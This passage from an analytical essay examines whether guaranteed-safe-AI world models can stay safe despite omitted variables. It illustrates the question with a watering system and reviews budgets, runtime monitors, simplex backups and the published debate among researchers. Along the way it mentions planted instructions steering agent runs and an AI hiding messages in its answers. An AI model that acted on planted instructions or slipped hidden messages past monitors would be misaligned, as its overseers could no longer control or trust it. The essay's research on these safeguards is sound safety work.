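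But a fixed *W* assumes that the influence of *z* never exceeds *W*, which is doubtful for a variable that accumulates. Suppose the engineers know only that each evening might add 0.01 litres to the possible effect. After *n* evenings, the daily loss could be as high as 5 + 0.01*n* litres. The verifier can then approve topping up to 20 litres for only 500 evenings, and to 30 litres for 1,500. After that it has to refuse every target, because any target that keeps the bed wet enough on a day of high loss could leave it too wet on a day of low loss.

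### Ranges taken from early data

The engineers also need a source for the 0.01, or *W*, and the obvious one is the record of past evenings. Suppose salt lowers the daily loss by 0.001 litres an evening. Over the first 100 evenings the lowest loss falls from 2 litres to 1.9, which nobody would notice. A cautious engineer adds half a litre of margin to each end and allows for losses from 1.5 to 5.5 litres. That margin is five times the shift so far, but after evening 500 the loss on a cool day can fall below 1.5 litres.

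Statistics can make the early range look better supported than it is. If none of 100 independent readings falls outside the range, we can be 95% confident that the chance of the next reading falling outside it is below about 3%. The bound holds if later evenings resemble the first hundred, but the salt makes them different.

A partial remedy is to let the certificate expire when the system leaves the conditions it was tested in. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for world models based on physics, where the specification would require that the system never leave the domain in which the theory is known to be accurate. For the garden, the certificate could lapse once the total water poured exceeds the total that the tests covered. This would limit the salt buildup, but only because someone chose litres poured as the boundary, whereas a limit on temperature would not have helped.

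Physical law gives ranges that always hold. For example, the bed can't lose a negative amount of water or more than it holds. But if the verifier must allow for the bed being dry tomorrow however much water anyone adds tonight, it can't approve any policy. A useful range therefore has to exclude some physically possible outcomes, and someone has to justify excluding them. This is hardest for human behaviour, because a range that covers everything the neighbour might do includes her opening the valve by hand.

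### Imprecise probability and infra-Bayesian models

The ranges so far treat every possibility alike, but the verifier can sometimes do better with rough probabilities for each one. The formal definition of a world model allows for this by using sets of probability distributions, which are studied in the theory of *imprecise probability*. Suppose a policy fails on any day when the bed loses less than 2 litres, and the engineers know only that the chance of such a day is between 0 and 10%. The verifier has to assume 10%, so the chance of at least one failure is at most 10% for a single evening and 52% for a week (1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>). A regulator who accepts a 10% chance of failure would therefore get certificates that last one evening.

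*Infra-Bayesian* models, which Vanessa Kosoy developed and Dalrymple and colleagues cite, extend this idea to a system that learns. An ordinary Bayesian learner divides its belief among complete descriptions of the world and can go badly wrong if the true description isn't among them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. The learner then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the hypothesis allows. It could learn a rule for water without assuming anything about soil chemistry.

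It would still score results by whatever its designers specified. If they specified the water level in the bed, the worst case over every possible world is the worst case for the bed. None of the methods above protects the neighbour's well in the no-feedback case, where *w* is always zero.

### Capping what every action must spend

Dalrymple and colleagues rank a specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no model, above the best world models on their scale. Some statements about the watering system are like that, though few about the garden are. For example, the truth of "The system pours at most 1,000 litres this year" doesn't depend on what happens underground, and a meter on the valve can enforce the limit.

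This is a *budget*, a cap on something that every action has to spend, such as energy, money, messages or uses of a permission. To turn it into a limit on harm, someone has to supply one more premise. Suppose an AI system sends messages, and no message moves any omitted quantity by more than 0.002 of that quantity's limit. Then 200 messages move it by at most

200 × 0.002 = 0.4

of the limit. The bound applies to trust, to the recipients' patience, and to anything else that nobody has thought of, all at once. It also covers the no-feedback case, which overapproximation doesn't, and it needs no assumption about fading, since fading only lowers the total.

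The bound applies only to the change, so the starting level also matters. If the recipients' patience is already 70% used up, another 40% is too much. The cap also has to cover all senders together, because ten systems with 200 messages each can move the same quantity by four times its limit. Starting from zero, the whole group can send 500 messages. Renewing the budget has the same effect as adding systems. A fresh 200 messages every month can add as much as 0.4 a month. At that rate, the level right after each month's messages stays below the limit only if at least 40% of the total fades before the next month's messages.

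### When one cheap action does great harm

The premise about 0.002 is the weak part. If one of the 200 messages contains a customer's password, or a sentence that a newspaper will print, it alone may use up the whole limit. Yet that message costs the same to send as the others, takes about as much electricity and needs the same permission. These things are easy to meter because they are similar from one action to the next, but the actions' effects are not.

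A probability can sometimes replace the premise. If each message has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of doing damage on that scale, the chance that at least one of the 200 does is at most 2%, even if dangerous messages tend to occur together. But somebody still has to justify the one-in-10,000 figure, and it is hard to see how they could do that for a kind of harm nobody has identified.

A cap also changes the system's behaviour. A system that used to send 2,000 short messages and is now limited to 200 has a reason to make each one longer, more persuasive and addressed to more people. If an engineer measured the effect of a typical message before introducing the cap, that measurement would then no longer apply. The system may also switch to phone calls if the cap doesn't cover them, which is an argument for metering something that all channels share.

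### Running totals for AI agents

In 2026 several researchers proposed budgets of this kind for AI agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) has the most detailed test, a simulation of a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will tolerate at most $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a day. Then a warning about rising prices gives all 50 agents a good reason to buy at once.

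Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, but total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, exposure reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept every run within the limit by charging each order to the account before it went through and refusing any that would overdraw it. A circuit breaker that stopped the agents once losses reached the limit let exposure rise to 2.2 times the limit when the loss figures arrived 50 ticks of the simulated clock late.

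The budget let through only 14% of the buying prompted by the warning, and once the money was spent, routine orders had to wait until the next period. Doubling the budget let more through, but up to a third of runs then exceeded the limit.

Each order reduces this budget by an estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds and cancellations. The estimate is set high enough to cover 95% of cases, which in the simulation is 52% of the order's value. This makes the budget far more useful than a simple count of orders, because a draft order that anyone can cancel uses up less of it than a signed contract. But the original difficulty remains, since the estimate can include only the losses somebody has thought of.

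Mohammadi measured what happens when charges are set wrong. At half the correct charge, 32% of runs went over the limit while the account still showed them within it. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through, which is a serious loss but one the operator can see. An effect missing from the list of charges is charged at zero. Mohammadi's design sensibly charges an unfamiliar type of action at the highest rate of any type it might belong to, but watering is a familiar type, so it would get its ordinary charge, with nothing added for the salt.

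The loss estimates also assume that losses are unrelated. When the simulated warning cut the recoverable share of every agent's orders from 75% to 25% at once, 59% of runs exceeded the limit. To see whether real agents act together like this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 published records of agent runs. In one set, a single planted instruction led, on average, to the same outside action in 84% of the runs that encountered it. Correlation doesn't affect a worst-case figure like the 0.002 per message, because that figure already assumes that every message has its largest possible effect.

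Other proposals use different units. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military agents, scores each action from 0 to 1 by how hard its consequences are to undo. The agent keeps a running total, and when the total reaches a level set by the commander, a human has to authorise the agent again. If people score each watering as 0, the total after ten years of watering is still 0.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses an insurance premium as its unit. The system prices each action against a safe default before carrying it out, and deducts the premium from a reserve that shrinks as the agent acts. If the reserve can't cover the premium, the system falls back to a milder action or asks for help.

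*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) deals more directly with rare actions that have large effects. It keeps one budget for a whole task, so risky early steps leave less for later ones. It samples each step's possible outcomes and uses the worst of them to decide how much of the budget the step takes up. For a message that might contain a password, this works better than taking an average. However, the samples can only reveal harms that the scoring method recognises, so a method that doesn't account for salt will find no harm in even the worst sampled outcome of watering.

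So a designer can choose between two kinds of budget, each requiring knowledge that may be missing. A budget that counts messages or litres needs a believable maximum effect per unit, but not a list of effects. A priced budget needs the list but not the maximum.

### Differential privacy as a precedent

There is one field where a budget does limit a harm whose causes nobody can list. Suppose a statistics office answers questions about a table of medical records, such as how many people in a district have diabetes. One answer gives away almost nothing about any individual, but with enough exact answers someone can work out what is in a particular person's record. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this by adding random noise to every answer. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two tables *D* and *D′* that differ in one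 person's record and any set *S* of answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

With ε at 0.1, the factor *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so what one record contains can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely.

The losses from separate answers add up, and the theory gives the total. Under *basic composition*, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 10. *Advanced composition*, a later result, gives a smaller figure in return for a small allowance δ′, which is roughly the chance that the bound doesn't hold. For *k* answers it is

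ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

With *k* = 100 and δ′ = 0.00001, this comes to 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9. The saving arises because the noise in an answer sometimes points towards a person's true record and sometimes away from it, so the losses partly cancel. The first term, which is most of the loss here, therefore grows with √*k*, as does the total change in an omitted variable that random noise pushes both ways. The smaller second term grows with *k*.

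Both totals are weak guarantees. An ε of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000, and an ε of 5.9 still allows about 350. An office that wants a meaningful guarantee after 100 answers has to add more noise to each one. But both totals are proven, and they hold whatever method or outside information an attacker uses.

The office doesn't need to know who the attackers are, for two reasons. First, it can work out the largest effect of one record from the question itself. Changing one person's record changes a count of people with diabetes by at most 1, so noise with a typical size of 10 hides the change at ε = 0.1. Second, an attacker can learn about the record only through the noisy answers, and no later calculation on those answers can increase the ratio in the definition.

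Messages lack both properties. Nobody can derive the largest possible effect of an email from its length or its list of recipients. And a message's effect can grow after it is sent, as when one recipient posts an embarrassing email and a million people read it.

Even in its own field, the privacy budget leaves out some effects that people may consider losses. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise the premiums of every smoker, including those whose records were not in the study. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss, because no single record made much difference to the finding.

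Ecology has something closer to a usable bound, because matter is conserved. The gardener can boil away a litre of tap water and weigh what is left. If the residue weighs 0.4 grams, then 4 litres an evening can leave behind at most 1.6 grams of any substance that doesn't boil off, or 5.8 kilograms over ten years, whether or not anyone has identified it. But this limit is in grams, and 5.8 kilograms of arsenic is far more harmful than 5.8 kilograms of chalk. To convert grams into a share of the harmful level, one has to know which substance it is.

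Reputation has no conserved quantity. Even where somebody measures it with a number, a budget may not change that number. For example, Gmail's spam limit is a percentage, so a company that sends half as many equally annoying messages has the same spam rate as before.

### Time limits

Approving a system for a limited period doesn't by itself limit the total effect of its actions. Suppose *z* starts at 0 and has a limit of 1, each action adds 0.02 that never fades, and each certificate covers 25 actions. One certificate then allows an increase of at most 0.5. But the verifier's model doesn't include *z*, so this increase gives the verifier no reason to refuse a second certificate, and after another 25 actions *z* reaches its limit.

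Something has to change between periods. If *z* loses 3% a day, a 30-day pause leaves 40% of it, and *z* never rises above about 0.84 in a system that rests for 30 days after every 25 actions. If *z* is salt in a closed bed, the pause doesn't lower it. For the water level, the engineers could instead use the pause to measure the daily loss again and start a new range from that measurement, so that the verifier only has to allow for one period's drift.

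A time limit can bound some kinds of accumulated quantity, as a missile-defence system shows. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the auditors of the US Congress, explains why a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile in February 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second since it was switched on. To predict where a missile would be next, it converted this count into a form that its 24-bit registers could only approximate, and the error grew with the count. The radar then looked for the missile in slightly the wrong place.

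| Hours since start | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Beyond about 20 hours, the target was outside the area the radar examined. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A crew that knew nothing about registers could still have bounded a variable they had no name for by restarting every eight hours. The shift would then never have exceeded 55 metres, which still left the target in view. The Patriot's original role may have set a similar bound by accident, since its designers expected it to operate for only a few hours at one location before moving.

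The time limit failed even though Israeli data had shown the drift two weeks before the attack. According to GAO, Army officials assumed that nobody ran the system for eight hours or more at a stretch. They warned users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### Restarting at a clean state

In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) use that term for a planned restart that stops a program gracefully and immediately starts it again in a clean internal state. A server meant to run forever can restart when it is least busy, and a long calculation can resume from its last saved checkpoint. The team built a reusable module to do this and report on its use at AT&T, including in a system that collected billing data.

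The classic use of periodic restarts is against memory leaks, where a program keeps allocating memory without releasing all of it. If a server with 1,000 megabytes free loses one megabyte per request, it fails at request 1,000. If it restarts every 500 requests, it never loses more than 500 megabytes. The operator doesn't have to find the leak, and the restart also clears unreleased file locks and accumulated rounding errors.

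Restarting a program helps only if something is accumulating. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that, in a mathematical model of a program, the failure rate settles at a constant level when no resources leak and rises as leaks build up. If the failure rate is constant, a program that has just restarted is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has run for a year, so restarting only wastes time. Huang and colleagues derive conditions under which restarting is worthwhile.

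A restart clears only the state held in the part of the machine that restarts. Restarts didn't fix the Spirit rover because the problem was also in flash memory, which a restart doesn't clear. Restoring a checkpoint also fails if the fault is already in the saved copy. Restarting the garden's computer clears its memory leaks but leaves the salt in the soil.

Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues (2018) address this problem in drones in *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control*. They refresh a drone's control software at short intervals, in case an attacker has altered it. Refreshing the software doesn't undo what the attacker has already done to the drone, which may be tilting towards the ground. So after every refresh, with communication still switched off, a safety controller flies the drone back to a small region around its planned position before normal flight resumes.

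This works only if the drone doesn't get too far away between refreshes. Romagnoli and colleagues calculate how far any permitted command could take it and set the interval accordingly, at 0.18 seconds for their simulated quadcopter. They don't need to know what the attack is. They also limit how hard the motors can turn the drone during normal flight, so that it strays more slowly and they can wait longer between refreshes. Their proof combines a range of possible influences, a cap on actions and a time limit.

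The proof covers twelve variables for the drone's position, orientation and speeds, but not its battery charge. Each cycle returns the drone to where it should be but uses a little charge, which no refresh restores. On a long enough flight, the motors could no longer deliver the thrust that the safety controller requires. This omission is easy to manage because pilots know about batteries, but nothing in the proof would reveal it to someone who didn't.

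### Backup controllers and what they can recover

The drone's safety controller is one of a family of designs called the *simplex architecture*. In these designs, a powerful controller that has not been fully verified handles normal operation, and a monitor switches control to a simpler backup when the system is about to breach its safety limits. In one example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls an aircraft and pulls it up before it hits the ground.

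In the original design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is often difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking plans while the system runs. They call a sequence of commands *permanently safe* if following it to the end, and then repeating its last command forever, keeps the system within its limits whatever the disturbances. At each step:

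1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as with a car parked at the roadside.
3. The monitor checks whether the sequence is permanently safe.
4. If it is, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the sequence it already has.

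The proof of safety is an induction. The system starts with a stored sequence that is permanently safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. The system therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. In a simulation of fifteen fighter aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but the same networks under this scheme kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

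A gatekeeper built this way only has to show that the next action leaves a way back, which is easier than proving that a policy is safe for all time. But "safe" and "way back" refer to the model's state. Mehmood and colleagues write that their checks assume an accurate model of the system, which they don't consider overly burdensome because conventional control theory assumes it too. That assumption is fair for aircraft, but not for the garden, where the model leaves out the salt.

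Suppose the garden's backup is a float valve, a mechanical device that keeps topping the bed up to 20 litres. In the model, the valve can hold the bed between 10 and 30 litres forever, so the verifier classifies every action of the main controller as recoverable. In the no-feedback case, this classification is correct, and the monitor never intervenes. If the monitor did intervene, the float valve would draw on the same tap and send the same salt to the well.

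In the feedback case, recovery eventually becomes impossible. In the garden where salt makes water run off and the nightly loss grows from 3 litres by 1% an evening, the loss exceeds the pump's maximum of 12 litres after about 140 evenings, and no controller using this pump can keep the bed at 20. The verifier's equation for recovery leaves out the same variable as its equation for normal operation, so the verifier keeps certifying a recovery that can't happen. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) makes the same point about physical damage, which can change how a machine responds until the original backup no longer works. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of safety methods for computer-controlled machines, notes that simplex designs protect mainly the controller and its built-in software.

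The backup can tolerate a wider range of conditions than the main system, though. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the backup against fewer requirements and under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. A float valve set at 25 litres keeps the bed within bounds for any nightly loss from 0 to 12 litres, while the main certificate covers only losses up to 5. In the salty garden, the loss passes 5 litres on evening 52. If a monitor detects this and switches to the float valve that night, the gardener has almost three months to find the cause before the pump reaches its maximum.

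These designs don't remove the salt. Removing it takes a physical action, and someone has to know what to remove and where it will go. For example, the gardener could restore the soil by flushing the bed with rainwater, but that would send ten years of salt into the neighbour's well in one afternoon.

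## Whether a world model can be adequate without being complete

Ranges, budgets and time limits work only if someone can justify the numbers behind them, such as the most that one action can change. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think engineers can justify enough of these numbers for a world model to leave out a great deal and still support a useful guarantee. Critics doubt this, and the two sides debated it publicly in 2024 and early 2025.

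### The case for soundness

Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, set out the supporters' case in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In her terms, a model is sound if every statement in it is true, and complete if one can deduce every truth from it. She argues that a guarantee needs a sound model but not a complete one. Suppose a model contains only the statement that a temperature will stay below 50. A proof that relies on this statement holds whether the real temperature is 20 or 49.

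Ammann gives her most detailed example in reply to Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification. Dickson claimed that nobody can predict whether a new virus will harm people without simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. Ammann replies that only a precise prediction, such as how often a patient will cough, would need this. To guarantee that the virus can't infect people, it would be enough to model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of cell membrane, and show that no pair lets the virus into the cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it overestimates the danger.

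Engineers can also leave out detail below a certain level. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball, so the team modelled it with three extra springs. This approximation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most humans. Nobody had proved a limit on the error, but Ammann points out that a monitor could compare the real ball with the simulated one and switch to a backup controller if they diverged.

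She makes a similar argument about model errors in general. A monitor can catch many of them while the system runs, and short horizons leave less time for them to matter. She adds that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the real world that could be wrong, but guaranteed safe AI at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can audit them.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands precision. But in each of her examples, the model includes the quantity that matters, if only vaguely or approximately. The garden model has no variable for salt. It is still sound by Ammann's definition, because everything in it about water is true and it contains nothing about the well.

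The virus check has the same weakness. A virus that can't enter human cells would pass even if it destroyed wheat or killed the useful bacteria in people's guts. A better model of human cell membranes wouldn't change this, because someone would still have to decide that wheat and gut bacteria matter.

Writing down assumptions helps a little with omissions. Nobody writes down an assumption they don't know they are making, but a reviewer who sees that the state consists of "litres of water" can ask what else is in the water. It would be much harder to ask this about a neural network that had learned to water gardens. Ordinary testing would also miss the salt unless a tester measured it, so omitted variables are not a special weakness of guaranteed safe AI. Certificates do carry a danger of their own, because people who have one may stop looking for omitted variables.

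### A few features that would be enough for survival

Dalrymple suggested a more ambitious way for a model to be adequate in December 2022. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* takes its name from the philosophical term for duties and prohibitions. It concerns features of a trajectory, which is the course of the world over a limited time as the world model describes it. Each feature is a number that is either zero or negative, and zero is the best possible value. The hypothesis is that there is a set of such features with three properties:

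- People can understand them.
- If all of them are near zero, we can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparable permanent loss.
- It is feasible to keep them at zero with technology that science can reach.

Dalrymple has compared this to protecting someone's hearing. If the sound stays below 80 decibels, one can be confident that it won't damage their ears, without understanding anything about music. In the same way, a list of prohibitions might prevent a catastrophe without describing a good future. He expects there to be a suitable property *Q* somewhere in the large gap between two others:

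everything that human values would ultimately endorse ⇒ *Q* ⇒ not killing everyone

*Q* is much narrower than human values as a whole, so it should be easier to write down. One candidate is a rule against crossing certain boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. The rule would cover violence and pandemics, which cross that boundary from outside, but not cancer, which starts inside the body.

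The hypothesis makes building a world model a much smaller task. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every effect relevant to the safety specification, and far fewer effects are relevant to a specification about existential safety. Designers can deliberately leave out a company's reputation and mild damage to a river. The gatekeeper can also work as designed even if the neighbour's well turns salty.

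Dalrymple intended this as a stop-gap to give people time to work on the harder problem of what a good future requires. He has since described the 2022 draft as largely outdated by his later programme thesis. But it is still useful here because it gives a reason to omit variables deliberately, whereas most omissions are oversights.

### What the hypothesis assumes about accumulation

Leaving out reputation or mild ecological harm is acceptable only if neither can build up to a catastrophe. The hypothesis must assume that no sequence of approved actions, across all systems and the whole period of use, can cause an existential catastrophe through omitted variables while the model still predicts that every feature will stay near zero.

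The example of hearing shows how easily such a premise can fail. Hearing damage depends on how long the noise lasts as well as how loud it is, so a noise limit that is safe for a working day may be too high for someone who hears the noise day and night for years.

Accumulation causes difficulty only when the model leaves out the quantity that accumulates. If the model includes the quantity, one of the features can be its running total, such as all the carbon dioxide emitted over thirty years, because the features describe whole trajectories.

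A designer could try to catch all of these at once by making the number of living people a feature. Extinction from any cause would then change a tracked variable, which rules out the no-feedback case for extinction but not for other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of freedom that leaves everybody alive.

But this only turns the problem into the feedback case. The verifier approves actions according to the population the model predicts, and that prediction will be wrong if the model lacks the variable that is going to kill people. A monitor that compares the predicted population with the real one may not give a clear warning until people are already dying. The hypothesis therefore needs a world model that is sound about survival. Dalrymple makes this a separate assumption, the *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, which is that it is feasible to train a predictive model that captures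 enough of the critical dynamics and is fully understood by a group of people.

The premise also has to cover combinations of omitted variables. Suppose AI systems run the water supply of every large city, and people slowly lose the ability to run it by hand. This does no harm while the systems work. Suppose the systems also all come to depend on one ageing component. Its failure would be a nuisance if people could still take over, but it might be a disaster if they couldn't. A reviewer who considered the lost skill and the ageing component separately could reasonably leave both out of the model.

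Using the system only as a stop-gap makes the premise easier to satisfy, because a world model used for ten years can leave out a variable that would take centuries to become dangerous. How much easier depends on the number and size of the actions. Dalrymple's 2022 plan included a period when an AI system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, which could cause in ten years a change that would otherwise take centuries.

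A rule about boundaries also has to track the total amount that crosses them, unless it forbids every crossing. A rule that strict would forbid cooking near an open window, because the fumes reach other people. But if the rule allows traces, a factory could release a chemical that each person absorbs in a harmless amount every day, and someone would have to add up those amounts to see whether they become harmful together.

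### The critics' case

Dickson accepts that mathematical proofs about software work, but he objects to extending them to the physical world, where he expects guarantees to apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations". His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but their proof did not cover the physical process of landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

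Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, and he attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their 2024 paper. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he makes the objection most relevant to omitted variables, which is that if you prove safety relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because supporters still have to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the harms people worry about and asking directly how each might occur.

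He also points out that reality is partly unknown. Biologists recently discovered genetic material in the human gut that folds into regular shapes, and they have little idea what it does. Nobody could have included it in a world model a few years earlier. Threat modelling also depends on what people can think of, but it starts from harms, so a person asked what could go wrong in the neighbourhood might mention the well sooner than an engineer asked to model a garden bed.

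Hatfield-Dodds was criticising a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA-synthesis machines that prove their products safe. Omohundro replied below Ammann's post that he and Tegmark assume a biosafety board supplies a list of permitted sequences, so the machine does not have to work out which sequences are harmless. The proof shows only that nobody can make anything else, which is much easier to prove. The board would still have to judge harm, and would have to consider quantities as well as sequences if a permitted product could build up in the environment.

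### Overapproximation and monitoring

In a comment on the same post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". The garden example partly supports him, because the verifier eventually could not approve any policy using the range that stayed sound, while the range taken from early data eventually excluded real losses.

His doubt is strongest where people are involved. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. Ammann's proposal for preventing an AI system from hiding messages in its solutions partly answers this. The system must prove that its solution is the only correct one. It can then either give that solution or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit that the system chooses.

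Another commenter turned this into a usage limit, assuming that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than *N* bits and letting them consult the system at most *N* times. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for *N* and that it would have to depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand over a year. In the terms used earlier, this means that the effect of the hostile bits partly fades.

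This budget limits what the system can do by choosing its words, but not how the correct answer affects the world. If the cheapest watering plan is unique and uses tap water, the system conveys at most one bit by proposing it, and the salt still builds up.

Hatfield-Dodds also favours monitoring, but he remarked that anyone who really believed in the guarantee would have to consider monitoring "entirely pointless". He is right about an unconditional guarantee about the world, but Ammann's guarantee is only that the system meets its specification if the world model is sound. Proving this gives no reason to believe that the model is sound, so it makes sense to monitor whether it still fits. In the no-feedback case, though, the model does fit, so monitoring the fit can't protect the well.

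### Omission, precision and cost

The objections call for different evidence, because some would remain even if proofs were free and every measurement exact.

| Objection | Supporters' reply | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are too large to verify (Hatfield-Dodds) | The proof is about the world model, not the network | Cost |
| Physical processes are far harder to verify than software (Dickson) | AI will help people build the models | Mostly cost |
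| Nobody can measure the starting conditions completely (Dickson) | Bounds are often enough | Precision for tracked variables, omission for the starting level of *z* |
| Guarantees will hold only for short periods (Dickson) | Verify again before the next period | Cost and precision, though *z* carries over between periods |
| Nobody can tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them (Dickson) | Cryptographic authentication and secure hardware | Trust in the hardware |
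| The world model may not match the world (both) | Sound ranges and monitoring | Precision if a value is wrong, omission if a variable is missing |

The objection that verification takes too much work is getting weaker. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When neural networks had to write verified programs themselves, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Easier proofs would let a verifier handle larger models and longer horizons, but they would not reveal that a model needs a variable for salt.

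The reply gives too little attention to starting conditions. A sensor can easily provide a bound on tonight's water level. But how long the garden can run safely also depends on how much more salt the well can hold, and an engineer who hasn't thought of the well has no reason to ask for a bound on that.

### Whether a model can represent its own omissions

A cautious designer might want the world model to include the possibility that it lacks something, so that the verifier could take this into account. Economists faced a similar problem in describing people who sign contracts without foreseeing something relevant. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give the example of someone who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it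 would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't, because the possibility has never crossed his mind.

Their theorem concerns models built from a set Ω of possible states. An event *E* is a subset of Ω, such as all the states in which it rains. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows that *E* has occurred, and *U*(*E*) is the set in which the agent is unaware of the possibility of *E*. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬*K*(*E*) contains the states in which the agent doesn't know *E*. Dekel and colleagues place three conditions on unawareness:

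1. *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of *E* doesn't know *E*, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
2. *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that he is unaware of a specific event *E*, so *K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty.
3. *AU introspection*: an agent who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*, so *U*(*E*) is contained in *U*(*U*(*E*)).

They then add a common assumption about knowledge called *necessitation*, which is that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Together, these leave no room for unawareness of anything. The proof takes four steps:

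1. Suppose the agent is unaware of *E* in some state. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of the event *U*(*E*).
2. By plausibility, he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know *U*(*E*).
3. By KU introspection, he doesn't know *U*(*E*) in any state. So "he doesn't know *U*(*E*)" is true in every state.
4. He has therefore failed to know something that is true in every state, which necessitation rules out.

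In symbols,

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅

Dropping necessitation doesn't help much if the agent still knows the consequences of what he knows, an assumption called *monotonicity*. Every event implies Ω, so an agent who doesn't know Ω can't know anything else. An agent unaware of even one possibility would therefore know nothing.

Dekel and colleagues explain the result informally. An agent who is unaware of some possibility can't fully understand the state space, but standard models require him to. They also consider a less careful definition, in which being "unaware" of a possibility only means having no knowledge of it at any level. In their example, Dr Watson fails to see what it means that no dog barked in the night. Under this definition, he is unaware that there might be a human intruder but aware that he is unaware of exactly this. They find that unreasonable,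 though they think it quite plausible for him to know that there is something he is unaware of.

The philosophers Peter Fritz and Harvey Lederman argued in 2015 that the theorem doesn't show that standard models rule out unawareness. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may be inadequate for one of them, but that there is no reason to think so for the other two. The choice of notion also matters in the garden. A reminder is enough for a gardener who knows about salt but isn't thinking about it tonight, but not for one who has never heard that tap water contains salt. A verifier whose model has no term for salt is more like the second gardener.

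Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided the theorem in 2006 by using several state spaces instead of one. For the garden, a poorer space would describe only water, and a richer one would describe water and salt. A rule connects them by deleting the salt from each richer state. The real situation can belong to the richer space while the agent reasons entirely in the poorer one. An agent can then be unaware of something and still meet all three of Dekel and colleagues' conditions. The proof's last step fails because "he doesn't know *U*(*E*)" is now true wherever it can be expressed, but the agent can't express it and so doesn't know it.

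### What follows for a catch-all variable

These results are about people's knowledge, and applying them to a gatekeeper is an inference. But an ideal verifier resembles the agent in the theorem in that it accepts every logical truth and every consequence of what it has proved, so it satisfies necessitation and monotonicity better than any person does.

Suppose engineers want the garden's verifier to refuse an action whenever it is unaware of salt. To write this rule in a single state space, they have to include salt as an event. But then the verifier can reason about salt, so it is no longer unaware of it. If the three conditions are the right ones, a standard world model can't contain a usable list of its own specific omissions.

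A catch-all variable is different. Engineers could add a variable *u* for "the largest share of any harmful limit that our actions may have used up", without naming salt or anything else. The theorem doesn't forbid this, because *u* is an ordinary variable that the verifier knows about. It corresponds to Watson knowing that there is something he has missed. With a charge *q*(*a*) for each action *a*, its rule could be

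*u′* = *u* + *q*(*a*)

and the specification could require *u* to stay below 1. The verifier would then stop the watering in time if the starting value and every charge were high enough.

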